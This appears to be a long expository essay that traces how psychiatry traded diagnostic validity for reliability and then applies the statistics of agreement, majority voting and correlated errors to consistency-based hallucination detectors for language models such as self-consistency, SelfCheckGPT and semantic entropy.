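The DSM-III criteria spread well beyond researchers, who might have kept treating them as a provisional tool. The first printing sold out immediately, and the American Psychiatric Association took about six months to catch up with orders. Andreasen describes how teachers built psychiatric training around the criteria and exams covered them, including the board certification exams that follow residency. Students memorized the lists and learned little about other symptoms, although the task force had intended each list as the minimum needed for a diagnosis rather than a full description.

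American insurers came to require a DSM diagnosis before paying for care, and schools and courts also used the categories. The introduction to DSM-III had cautioned that any use of the manual to justify insurance payments or determine legal responsibility needed critical examination in each case.

According to Kendell and Jablensky, grant-giving organizations and journal editors pressed researchers to use the same categories, defining their subjects by the official DSM or ICD criteria. The funders and editors had a good reason, since "schizophrenia" had meant different things in different hospitals and nobody could repeat a study without knowing which patients it covered. Kendell and Jablensky accept that all science needs explicit definitions, but they consider it rarely justified to require the official one when nobody has shown that the official category is valid.

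This pressure could hide evidence that might have corrected the categories. Suppose a blood marker perfectly identifies one biological illness, and that 30 percent of people diagnosed with depression have this illness, along with 30 percent of people diagnosed with an anxiety disorder. Researchers would find that the marker missed 70 percent of patients with depression and could not distinguish between the two diagnoses. They would probably discard a perfect test because they had scored it against the wrong reference labels. Insel similarly argues that doctors would have been wrong to reject the electrocardiogram just because many patients with chest pain have normal readings.

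Hyman uses "reification" to mean the habit of treating a category as a real thing because it has a name. *ADHD and reification* repeats Hyman's quotation from John Stuart Mill that people tend to believe "whatever received a name must be an entity or thing". A clinician may diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) because a child is restless and inattentive. Telling the child's parents that ADHD is the reason for the restlessness is then circular, because the restlessness was the evidence for the diagnosis.

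Kirmayer and Crafa (2014) argue in *What kind of science for psychiatry?* that research can make a diagnostic category seem more solid, because each study adds to the literature about it. But even thousands of papers on a disorder may show only that researchers have kept using the same definition.

NIMH tried to escape this cycle with the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, a framework that organizes research around broad functions rather than diagnoses. Its first version had five domains: responses to threat and loss, responses to reward, cognition, social processes, and arousal. Researchers can study each domain at several levels, from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports. Under RDoC, a clinical trial might enrol everyone at a mood clinic instead of only those who meet the criteria for major depression. NIMH did not offer RDoC as a way to diagnose patients. Two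 weeks after Insel's post, he and Jeffrey Lieberman, then president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association, wrote in *DSM-5 and RDoC* that the two systems were complementary and that the DSM was the best information available for clinical diagnosis.

Critics doubted that RDoC was as independent of expert opinion as its supporters hoped. Kirmayer and Crafa point out that leading experts chose its domains in roundtable discussions, much as committees had chosen the DSM's categories. They also question the assumption that mental disorders are disorders of brain circuits, since a person's social world may help cause and maintain a mental disorder.

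Montero-Espinoza adds that researchers who abandon the DSM's categories usually keep its symptoms, which have measurement problems of their own. A person may count as having anhedonia, a loss of pleasure, on one questionnaire but not on another. The developers of one well-known pair of scales tried to exclude the kind of anhedonia they associated with depression. Researchers who used those scales to look for anhedonia across diagnoses would bring an old diagnostic boundary back into their data.

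### The case for putting reliability first

The DSM-III task force did not claim to have settled validity. The manual's introduction listed the evidence still missing for most categories, including the course and outcome of the illness, family history and response to treatment. It described the manual as "one still frame" in a continuing process and predicted that further study would change many of the criteria. Robins and Guze's method influenced the task force, but according to Rodríguez Puente, nobody applied it systematically to the manual.

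Regier and colleagues defend psychiatry's decision to seek agreement on diagnoses before establishing their accuracy. If clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, each clinic will put a different mixture of patients under the same name, and researchers cannot expect those patients to share a cause or respond to the same treatment. Low reliability also mathematically limits how well a diagnosis can predict anything else. They accept that high reliability does not make a diagnosis accurate. Doctors can measure fever reliably, but patients with a fever do not all have the same disease.

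This argument supports the decision to pursue reliability, but the results weaken the claim that the DSM achieved it. Insel praised the DSM's reliability months after the DSM-5 trials had reported a kappa of 0.28 for major depression. Hyman, by contrast, considers the failure to reach high agreement one of the manual's faults. The criteria for depression group together patients with very different symptoms, and clinicians still often disagree about who meets them.

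Kendell and Jablensky offer a different defence, which separates validity from usefulness. They call a diagnosis valid only if it has a natural boundary. If psychiatrists define a disorder by its symptoms, that boundary is a "zone of rarity", a region between two disorders, or between a disorder and health, where few people fall. If doctors define it by something more basic, such as a gene, the boundary is a clear difference at that level. Down's syndrome meets this standard because nearly everyone who has it carries a full extra copy of chromosome 21, and intermediate forms are uncommon. Most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, had not been shown to have a natural boundary of either kind when they wrote.

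A diagnosis can be very useful even if it has no natural boundary. High blood pressure shades into normal blood pressure, yet doctors choose a cut-off and treat people above it. A diagnosis of schizophrenia likewise helps a psychiatrist predict relapse and choose a drug. How useful a definition is depends on the task. A narrow definition of schizophrenia works better for predicting outcome, while a much broader one picks out a condition that is more strongly inherited. Both definitions can be useful, even though at most one can be valid if validity requires a single correct boundary.

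Part of the dispute is therefore about what "validity" means. Spitzer treated "validity" and "clinical utility" as near synonyms, and considered a diagnosis valid to the extent that it provides information beyond its own definition. Many DSM diagnoses have some validity by that standard. Kendell and Jablensky used a stricter one, under which a category is either valid or not, and most have not been shown to be valid. The stricter meaning matters when researchers search for a biological cause, while Spitzer's is closer to what a clinician needs when choosing a treatment.

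Shared definitions have also helped patients. According to *Problem-sustaining patterns*, the more reliable classifications made decades of treatment research possible, because researchers could test an intervention on a named group and others could compare the results. The same work argues, however, that the findings are hard to apply to an individual patient when the group differs from what the classification assumed.

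### Whether there was any validity to lose

There is little evidence that psychiatrists in 1980 had a more valid system available, although the word "sacrificed" implies that they did. The older diagnoses had neither laboratory tests nor good agreement to support them. Montero-Espinoza writes that the task force put off validation because it knew too little about possible validators, and hoped that better reliability would make validation easier. Hyman, one of the manual's severest critics, also attributes the problem to a lack of data rather than the use of experts.

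When data did arrive, different kinds of evidence did not support the same categories. Family studies found several disorders clustering among the relatives of people with schizophrenia, depression or bipolar disorder. Kirmayer and Crafa note that antidepressants also work for panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so response to treatment did not separate these conditions from depression. Many patients' symptoms changed so much over the years that their diagnoses changed too. In 2014 Insel reported that psychiatry still had no rigorously tested biological marker that could guide patient care for any disorder.

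Genetic research gave the strongest reason to doubt the old boundaries. Hyman (2015) reports that schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share about 70 percent of the common genetic variants involved, and schizophrenia and autism about 20 percent. Perhaps a thousand genes contribute to each disorder, most of them only slightly. If risk accumulates this way, even a committee that had ignored reliability would have found no sharp biological line between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

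The genetic studies also complicate Hyman's claim that the DSM imprisoned research. By 2015 geneticists had analysed DNA from nearly 50,000 people with schizophrenia. Pooling data from so many patients around the world would have been much harder without a shared definition. Researchers started with the official categories and still found evidence against their boundaries.

The DSM's categories may well have delayed the development of better ones. According to Hyman, little research on mental illness before the genetic findings could have led to more than small adjustments to the DSM. We can't know how research after 1980 would have gone under looser rules for grants and journals, so the length of any delay is a matter of judgment. Choosing explicit criteria is easier to defend than later insisting that everyone use the same ones. RDoC is a partial test of freeing researchers from the DSM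 categories, and so far that has not been enough to replace them. Insel called RDoC a decade-long project in 2013, but in 2026 Rodríguez Puente still describes the DSM as the most widely used and influential psychiatric classification.

### The dispute over future revisions

The debate in 2026 over the DSM's future is partly about how much can be decided by evidence. Since DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association has let people propose changes whenever new evidence becomes available. Its guide for proposers lists eleven validators and gives priority to six: family patterns, biological markers, functional impairment, diagnostic stability, course of illness and response to treatment. The guide does not explain why these six matter most.

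The ranking matters because validators can conflict. Kendler compared two ways of dividing schizophrenia into subtypes. One, by Tsuang and Winokur, gave more reliable diagnoses and did better in follow-up assessments. The other, from the ninth edition of the *International Classification of Diseases*, gave diagnoses that were more stable over the long term and ran more strongly in families. Neither was better on every test, and more data of the same kinds would not show how much weight to give a family study against a follow-up study. The example also shows the trade-off Andreasen described, in which greater reliability comes with less of one kind of validity.

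The philosopher Miriam Solomon and Kendler concluded in 2021 that committees need value judgments to resolve such conflicts and to decide how much evidence is enough. They wanted more rigorous and reproducible ways of making those judgments. Solomon has since argued that bringing in values may make matters worse, because committees have no agreed rule for choosing which values to apply. Rodríguez Puente is more sympathetic and argues that validation could not reach a conclusion without value judgments, although any particular one may be mistaken. If that is right, outside evidence can narrow the choice between diagnoses, but a committee will still have to agree on the final choice.

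Boberg and colleagues suggest that refining the criteria may not be enough to produce high agreement, since agreement is still modest after decades of refinement. Their survey cannot show whether they are right, because it did not ask doctors to work through the criteria.

### Where doctors disagreed, and where they were wrong

Unlike the field trials, the same survey had a reference diagnosis for each patient. Each doctor received two of nine written cases at random, and 66 percent of the 1,902 diagnoses matched the reference.

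| Case | Reference diagnosis | Doctors who matched it | Most common diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schizophrenia | 37% | OCD (41%) |
| 2 | Schizophrenia | 43% | Personality disorder (45%) |
| 3 | Schizophrenia | 54% | Same as reference |
| 4 | Schizotypal disorder | 38% | Same as reference |
| 5 | Bipolar disorder | 94% | Same as reference |
| 6 | Depressive disorder | 88% | Same as reference |
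| 7 | Anxiety disorder | 73% | Same as reference |
| 8 | OCD | 92% | Same as reference |
| 9 | Personality disorder | 72% | Same as reference |

The doctors' answers had the lowest entropy in cases 5, 6 and 8, where 88 to 94 percent of doctors gave the reference diagnosis. Entropy was highest in the four cases of schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder. In all five cases where more than 70 percent of doctors gave the same answer, that answer was the reference diagnosis. In the other four cases, the most common answer was right only twice, so disagreement was a useful warning that the most common answer might be wrong.

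The most common diagnosis matched the reference in seven of the nine cases, or 78 percent, compared with 66 percent for individual diagnoses. Entropy was a good but imperfect guide to the two cases where the most common diagnosis was wrong. Case 4 had the highest entropy, yet its most common diagnosis was right. Boberg and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the entropies of cases 1, 2 and 3. If these count as ties, entropy has an AUROC of about 0.79 for detecting when the most common diagnosis is wrong, but this estimate is very imprecise because there were only two errors to detect.

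The wrong answers also followed a pattern. Doctors were good at recognizing OCD in case 8, but many also diagnosed it in case 1, where the reference diagnosis was schizophrenia. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors focused on conspicuous symptoms such as obsessions and gave too little weight to signs of psychosis. If each case received a similar number of answers, doctors gave about a third of their OCD diagnoses to patients with a different reference diagnosis. Their skill at recognizing typical OCD was therefore a poor guide to how far to trust their OCD diagnoses in other cases.

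How much these results show about accuracy depends on where the reference diagnoses came from. The researchers wrote seven of the cases themselves to fit the ICD-10 criteria, settled the diagnoses by consensus and had senior psychiatrists review them independently. They adapted the other two from a published ICD-10 casebook. They describe the reference diagnoses as points of comparison rather than definitive truth. ICD-10 ranks disorders, and when a patient's symptoms fit more than one, the higher-ranked diagnosis takes precedence. A doctor who chose OCD in case 1 may have noticed every symptom but failed to apply that rule.

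The 66 percent therefore measures how often doctors agreed with a smaller group of experts who worked from the same classification. This is a reasonable test of whether doctors use ICD-10 as intended, but it cannot expose an error in ICD-10 itself. If ICD-10's definition of bipolar disorder combined two different illnesses, 94 percent of doctors would still have matched the reference in case 5. The seven new cases are also fictional, so nobody can check for such an error by following up the patients or studying their relatives.

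## When agreement tracks correctness

In the survey by Boberg and colleagues, strong agreement pointed to the reference diagnosis, but in other settings a group can agree just as strongly on a wrong answer. The likely outcome depends on how often the judges are right and whether they make the same mistakes.

### Two raters

Suppose two raters mark model outputs as "fine" or "faulty", and half the outputs are in fact faulty. Each rater is right with probability *p* on either kind of output. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one rater does not make a mistake by the other on the same output any more or less likely. The raters agree if both are right, which has probability *p*², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Two wrong raters always match because there is only one wrong answer. So

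agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Each rater marks half the outputs as faulty, so chance agreement is 0.5 and the formula for kappa simplifies to

kappa = (2*p* − 1)²

| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement | Kappa | Share of agreed verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 99% |

The correlation between a rater's verdicts and the truth is 2*p* − 1, the square root of kappa. At an accuracy of 0.9, kappa is 0.64 and the correlation is 0.8. An evaluator who knew that all these assumptions held could work out without an answer key that raters with a kappa of 0.64 were each 90 percent accurate.

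Raters who are wrong 90 percent of the time would have the same kappa, because swapping *p* and 1 − *p* leaves both formulas unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

Independence is harder to defend. Two raters who follow the same mistaken rule, such as passing every output that cites a source, will agree on every output, so their kappa is 1 whether the rule is right 95 percent of the time or 55 percent. Partly shared mistakes also make raters look more accurate than they are. If each rater is right 90 percent of the time but their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 91 percent of outputs and kappa is 0.82. An evaluator who assumed independence would estimate their accuracy at 95 percent. About 6 percent of the verdicts they agreed on would be wrong, compared with about 1 percent if their mistakes were independent.

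The formula for kappa also assumes that half the outputs are faulty. If only 5 percent are faulty, two independent raters who are each 90 percent accurate still agree 82 percent of the time, but their kappa falls to 0.25. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes the same effect in medical tests.

### The ceiling on validity

The square root in the two-rater case is an instance of a general result from classical test theory, the standard mathematical account of tests and questionnaires. The theory splits each observed score into a true score and a random error. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, define the true score as the average a person would get over a large number of repeated measurements under identical conditions. Reliability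 is the squared correlation between observed scores and true scores, and it equals the correlation between two equivalent measurements. It follows that

validity ≤ √reliability

where validity is the correlation between the observed score and an outside criterion, such as a later outcome.

A diagnosis's correlation with any criterion can't exceed the square root of the diagnosis's reliability, which is the basis for the argument that unreliable diagnoses predict little. If we treat kappa as the reliability, the kappa of 0.28 for major depression in the DSM-5 trials limits that correlation to 0.53, while the kappa of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder limits it to 0.88.

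Validity can be low even when the cap is high. It reaches the cap only if the criterion is the true score itself, and Smits and colleagues expect it to be much lower in practice. A true score is the average of repeated measurements, so it can be wrong. If two raters apply the same mistaken rule, their true score is the verdict that rule gives. Reliability is then perfect and the cap is 1, but the ratings' correlation with the truth may be close to 0.

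Raising reliability can even lower validity. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, recounts an explanation that Tucker published in 1946. Suppose all the questions on a test were equally hard and measured ability without error. Each student would then get every question right or every question wrong, so the test could not distinguish a good student from an excellent one.

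The loss can be substantial. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and a test has ten questions, each of which half the students get right. If the questions correlate at 0.44 with one another, the total score correlates at about 0.90 with ability. If the questions correlate perfectly, the score's correlation with ability falls to 0.80.

Test theorists disagreed about how much the attenuation paradox mattered. Lord (1954) argued in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that the usual correlation was the wrong measure of validity and that a measure allowing for curved relationships should replace it. With that measure, the paradox arose over a smaller range but did not disappear. Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated its extent in real tests. Engelhard reports in *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* that Tucker accepted the theory but still considered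 it "safer for the reliabilities to be too high".

Raising a test's reliability can also lower its validity by narrowing what the test covers. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* that test developers who keep the items that agree best with one another may drop whole parts of the subject. Smits and colleagues give an example based on 242 patients' answers to ten questions from a depression questionnaire. They chose five questions to maximize Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on how well items agree, and five to best predict a diagnosis from a structured interview. The two sets shared only one question. The first set had a higher alpha than the second (0.80 versus 0.63) but a lower correlation with the diagnosis (0.33 versus 0.40).

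Both correlations are far below the cap, so this result is consistent with it. Alpha also underestimates reliability when items cover different things. The sample is small and the gap is modest, but the same risk applies to grading AI outputs. An evaluator who deletes every criterion on which raters disagree may get a consistent score that covers less of what makes an answer good.

### Majorities and shared causes of error

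In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed how much more reliable a majority can be than a single judgment. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, independently of the others, a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

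If three voters are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. That probability rises to 0.837 with five such voters and 0.922 with eleven. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than one voter alone.

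Under these assumptions, a larger margin is also stronger evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by *d* votes:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*d*)

If three voters are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority answer is right 93 percent of the time when they are unanimous and 70 percent of the time when they split two to one, so a two-to-one majority is no more reliable than a single voter. With fourteen such voters, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall but only 84.5 percent of the time after an 8–6 split.

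Voters who never speak to each other may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence or training, make people right or wrong together. The false complaints of Rosenhan's pseudopatients were one such cause.

Suppose the witnesses at a trial are honest in five cases out of six and convincing liars in the sixth. Each juror is right 80 percent of the time when the witnesses are honest and 20 percent of the time when they lie, or 70 percent overall. A jury of eleven is then right in about 83 percent of cases, and no larger jury can do better than five in six. If the jurors were independent, a large enough jury would almost never be wrong. A very large jury will split about 80 to 20 whether the witnesses are honest or lying, so the size of its majority doesn't show whether the verdict is wrong.

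The same example shows why it is hard to satisfy both of Condorcet's assumptions at once. The jurors' mistakes are independent if we consider only cases with honest witnesses or only cases with lying ones, but jurors are usually wrong when the witnesses lie. Across all cases, jurors are usually right, but their mistakes are not independent.

Correlation also limits how much extra voters add. If any two voters' correctness has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the share of correct votes is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be with independent voters. Dividing the number of voters by this factor gives an effective number:

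effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten voters with *r* = 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent voters, and even a million would count as no more than 2. Survey researchers developed the formula because people in one household tend to give similar answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to a panel of nine LLM judges and found that the panel had about 2.2 effective votes.

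Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this formula is exact for estimating average accuracy but not for choosing an answer. In the trial example, *r* is about 0.24. Both *r* and the average accuracy of 70 percent would be about the same if the jurors were right 96 percent of the time in 42 percent of cases and 51 percent of the time in the rest. But the jurors would then be more likely to be right than wrong in every case, so a large enough jury would almost always reach the right verdict. An evaluator needs to know how often a shared cause of error is strong enough to mislead most of the judges, which cannot be determined from the correlation alone.

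### Repeated samples from one model

Samples from one model nearly meet the independence assumption when the question, prompt and temperature are fixed, because each is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. Bay and Yearick analysed five runs in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempted the same mathematics problems, and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed from run to run. The rate varied widely between problems, so samples can be mostly right on one problem and mostly wrong on another.

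As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the samples approaches the probability the model gives it, so the most common answer converges on the model's most probable one. If that answer is wrong, further sampling makes the vote worse. If a model answers a yes/no question incorrectly 60 percent of the time, a single sample is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of 11 samples is right 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 51 is right about 7 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the 11 samples is right is greater than 99 percent, but voting can't identify which one.

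The number of samples needed to identify a model's most probable answer depends on that answer's lead over the runner-up. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives a bound by which about 150 samples are enough for 95 percent certainty if the lead is 20 percentage points, and about 600 if it is 10 points. The theorem assumes that the most probable answer is correct. Extra samples make it clearer which answer the model is most likely to give, but they provide no new evidence about whether that answer is true.

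When a question has more than two possible answers, voting picks the right one if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even if the model is right less than half the time. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that an answer given in 20 percent of samples can win if the other 80 percent are all different.

Bay and Yearick measured how much this helps, using 256 samples from the same small Llama model for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27 percent of the time, while the most common answer was right for 45 percent of the problems. More than half the samples were right for only 20 percent of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the wrong answers were split among several values. The vote's accuracy stopped improving at about 64 samples. At least one sample was right for 88 percent of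 the problems, but for nearly half of those, the most common answer was wrong.

Stronger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) took nine samples per problem from GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 500 problems. For each model, on 6.6 percent of the problems, the right answer appeared at least once but the same wrong answer appeared more often.

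Wrong answers may scatter less when a model reasons before it answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off and changed nothing else about the model. In all ten comparisons, two randomly drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Two matching answers are then weaker evidence of correctness than they would be if errors scattered more. The overall harm was smaller than this might suggest, because reasoning also reduced the number of problems where the variety of answers could affect the result.

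Voting can still reduce accuracy on difficult questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems and found that, for most problems, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample. Agreement among a few samples did not identify these problems well enough to prevent the losses.

Adding clinicians can change a majority by bringing in people with different diagnostic habits. In the US-UK Diagnostic Project, British psychiatrists exposed a habit that more American psychiatrists might have repeated. Adding samples from a model can't change a majority in this way, because every sample comes from the same probabilities as the earlier ones.

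### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians can sometimes estimate accuracy from agreement alone, but with fewer than three raters they need outside information. Walter and Irwig explain why by counting unknowns. For a yes/no judgment, each rater has two error rates, one for missing true cases and one for raising false alarms, and the share of true cases is also unknown. Two raters give five unknowns, but their four combinations of answers supply only three independent frequencies. Three raters give seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

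In a simple extension of the two-rater model, three raters have different accuracies, and the kappa between any two is the product of their correlations with the truth. Suppose the kappas are 0.48 between raters A and B, 0.32 between A and C, and 0.24 between B and C. Multiplying A's two kappas and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, the square of A's correlation with the truth. That correlation is 0.8, so A is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C.

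Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general version for medical records that also handles more than two categories. The method starts with a guess at each true answer, such as the majority opinion. It uses those guesses to estimate each rater's error rates, then uses the error rates to revise the guesses, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

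Walter and Irwig fitted this kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs, and all three agreed on 91 percent of the men. By the model's estimate, the radiologists still missed 24, 36 and 25 percent of the true cases. Agreement was high mainly because most of the men did not have the condition.

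These estimates assume that the radiologists made their mistakes independently. The second radiologist appeared to be the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third may simply have shared errors. Clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, and the model treats these shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy, so it underestimates the error rates. Three raters provide too little data to test the assumption, because estimating the seven unknowns uses up all seven frequencies. A fourth rater makes a test possible, though the test may miss a real correlation. Better statistical methods also helped little on Kohli's panels, where the Dawid-Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

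Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found a different way to estimate accuracy from disagreement. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, they trained the same type of neural network twice on the same data, with different randomness in training. The two networks disagreed on new, unlabelled data at a rate close to their error rate on those data.

They attributed this to calibration, meaning that the share of retrained networks that choose an answer matches how often that answer is right. Suppose 80 percent of the networks label one kind of image "cat" and 20 percent label it "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If 80 percent of these images show cats and the rest show dogs, a randomly chosen network is also wrong 32 percent of the time. But if only 60 percent show cats, the error rate rises to 44 percent while disagreement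 stays at 32 percent.

The same disagreement rate can therefore imply different accuracies. If two raters disagree on 18 percent of yes/no questions, the independent-error model gives an accuracy of 90 percent, while the result for retrained networks gives 82 percent. An evaluator has to know which model applies and can't learn that from the disagreement rate.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, questioned how useful the method is in practice. They found that calibration can worsen as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate matters most. Checking calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Repeated samples from a language model have the same problem. An evaluator can treat an 80 percent vote share as an 80 percent chance of being right only after checking that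 such answers are right about 80 percent of the time on similar questions.

Agreement is good evidence of correctness under these conditions:

- The right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. For a yes/no question, this means that each judge is right more than half the time.
- This holds for the kind of question at hand, and not just on average across easy and misleading questions.
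- The judges' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, or the evaluator knows how much they overlap.
- If the evaluator treats the level of agreement as a probability of being right, labelled examples of the same kind have confirmed that the two match.

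## How detectors based on repeated samples work

Consistency-based detectors rely on the assumption that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. The main methods differ in whether they compare final answers, sentences or meanings.

### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to make answers more accurate rather than to detect errors. Their prompt contains a few worked examples, which lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model solves the same problem 40 times at a moderate temperature. A program extracts whatever follows "The answer is" in each solution, and the most common result becomes the final answer.

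In one example, a model had to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different methods. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

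On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The much smaller UL2-20B improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave that solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.1 percent, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

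The share of samples that gave the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so a detector can use that share to flag likely errors. This works only if a program can match the answers exactly, as with numbers or multiple-choice options. It also doesn't check the reasoning. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, a model correctly answered "no" in two samples, but one of them relied on inaccurate population figures.

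### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

A biography has no single final answer to count across samples, so *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence separately. The model writes the passage once at temperature 0 and then writes 20 more versions at temperature 1. In the most accurate variant, a language model is asked whether each of the 20 versions supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and any other answer as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If the answer is yes for 4 versions and no for the other 16, the sentence scores 0.8.

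A variant that needs less computation uses a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text implies or contradicts another. The sentence's score is the average probability that the other versions contradict it. The simplest variant finds the sentence's rarest word across all the versions, since a name or date that appears only once is probably a guess.

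To test these variants, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flagged sentences that are wrong as the detector flags more. About 73 percent of the sentences contained an error, so random flagging would score about 73 out of 100.

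| Method | All sentences with errors | Fabricated sentences in partly accurate passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random flagging | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best version for each test) | 87.5 | 38.9 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| NLI model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Language model | 93.4 | 53.2 |

The second test is harder because it leaves out passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the language-model variant scored 93.6 on the first test and 65.3 on the second. The model's own samples were therefore almost as useful as a reference text when errors were everywhere, but clearly less useful for finding made-up statements in a partly accurate passage.

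### Semantic entropy

Ordinary entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* to fix this. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France says "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings but only 0.33 over the two meanings.

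The method first has the model answer the question several times. A natural language inference (NLI) model then groups the answers, putting two together only if each implies the other. It takes the question as input along with each answer, because the word "Paris" implies nothing by itself. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

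Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They draw the answer they want to check at a temperature of 0.1, and ten more answers at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy. They also offer a version that replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group. It performs about as well and works with models that return only text.

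They give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, which sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose that seven of ten samples say G12C, two say G12D and one names another protein. Then

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Ten samples with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, whether the answer is right or wrong, and ten samples with different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The user has to choose a threshold above which the system declines to answer, shows a warning or looks for a source.

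The grouping step resembles psychiatry's diagnostic checklists. Two clinicians can record different symptoms and still agree on the diagnosis, just as two replies can use different words and fall into the same group. In both cases, broader categories produce more agreement. But ten samples from one model are more like one clinician rating the same recording ten times than like ten clinicians, and repeated ratings by one clinician should give the highest agreement.

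Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Meta's OPT-30B model. Its AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Ten samples contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model answered a trivia question correctly and 3.9 when it answered incorrectly. Simply counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and simple maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. A right answer still had higher semantic entropy than a wrong one about a fifth of the time.

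Long passages need extra steps, because a model that rewrites a biography may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 break each biography into separate claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times. The researchers computed the entropy over those three answers and the original claim, then averaged it across the six questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, 45 of which were false, this method detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

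### The errors these methods can catch

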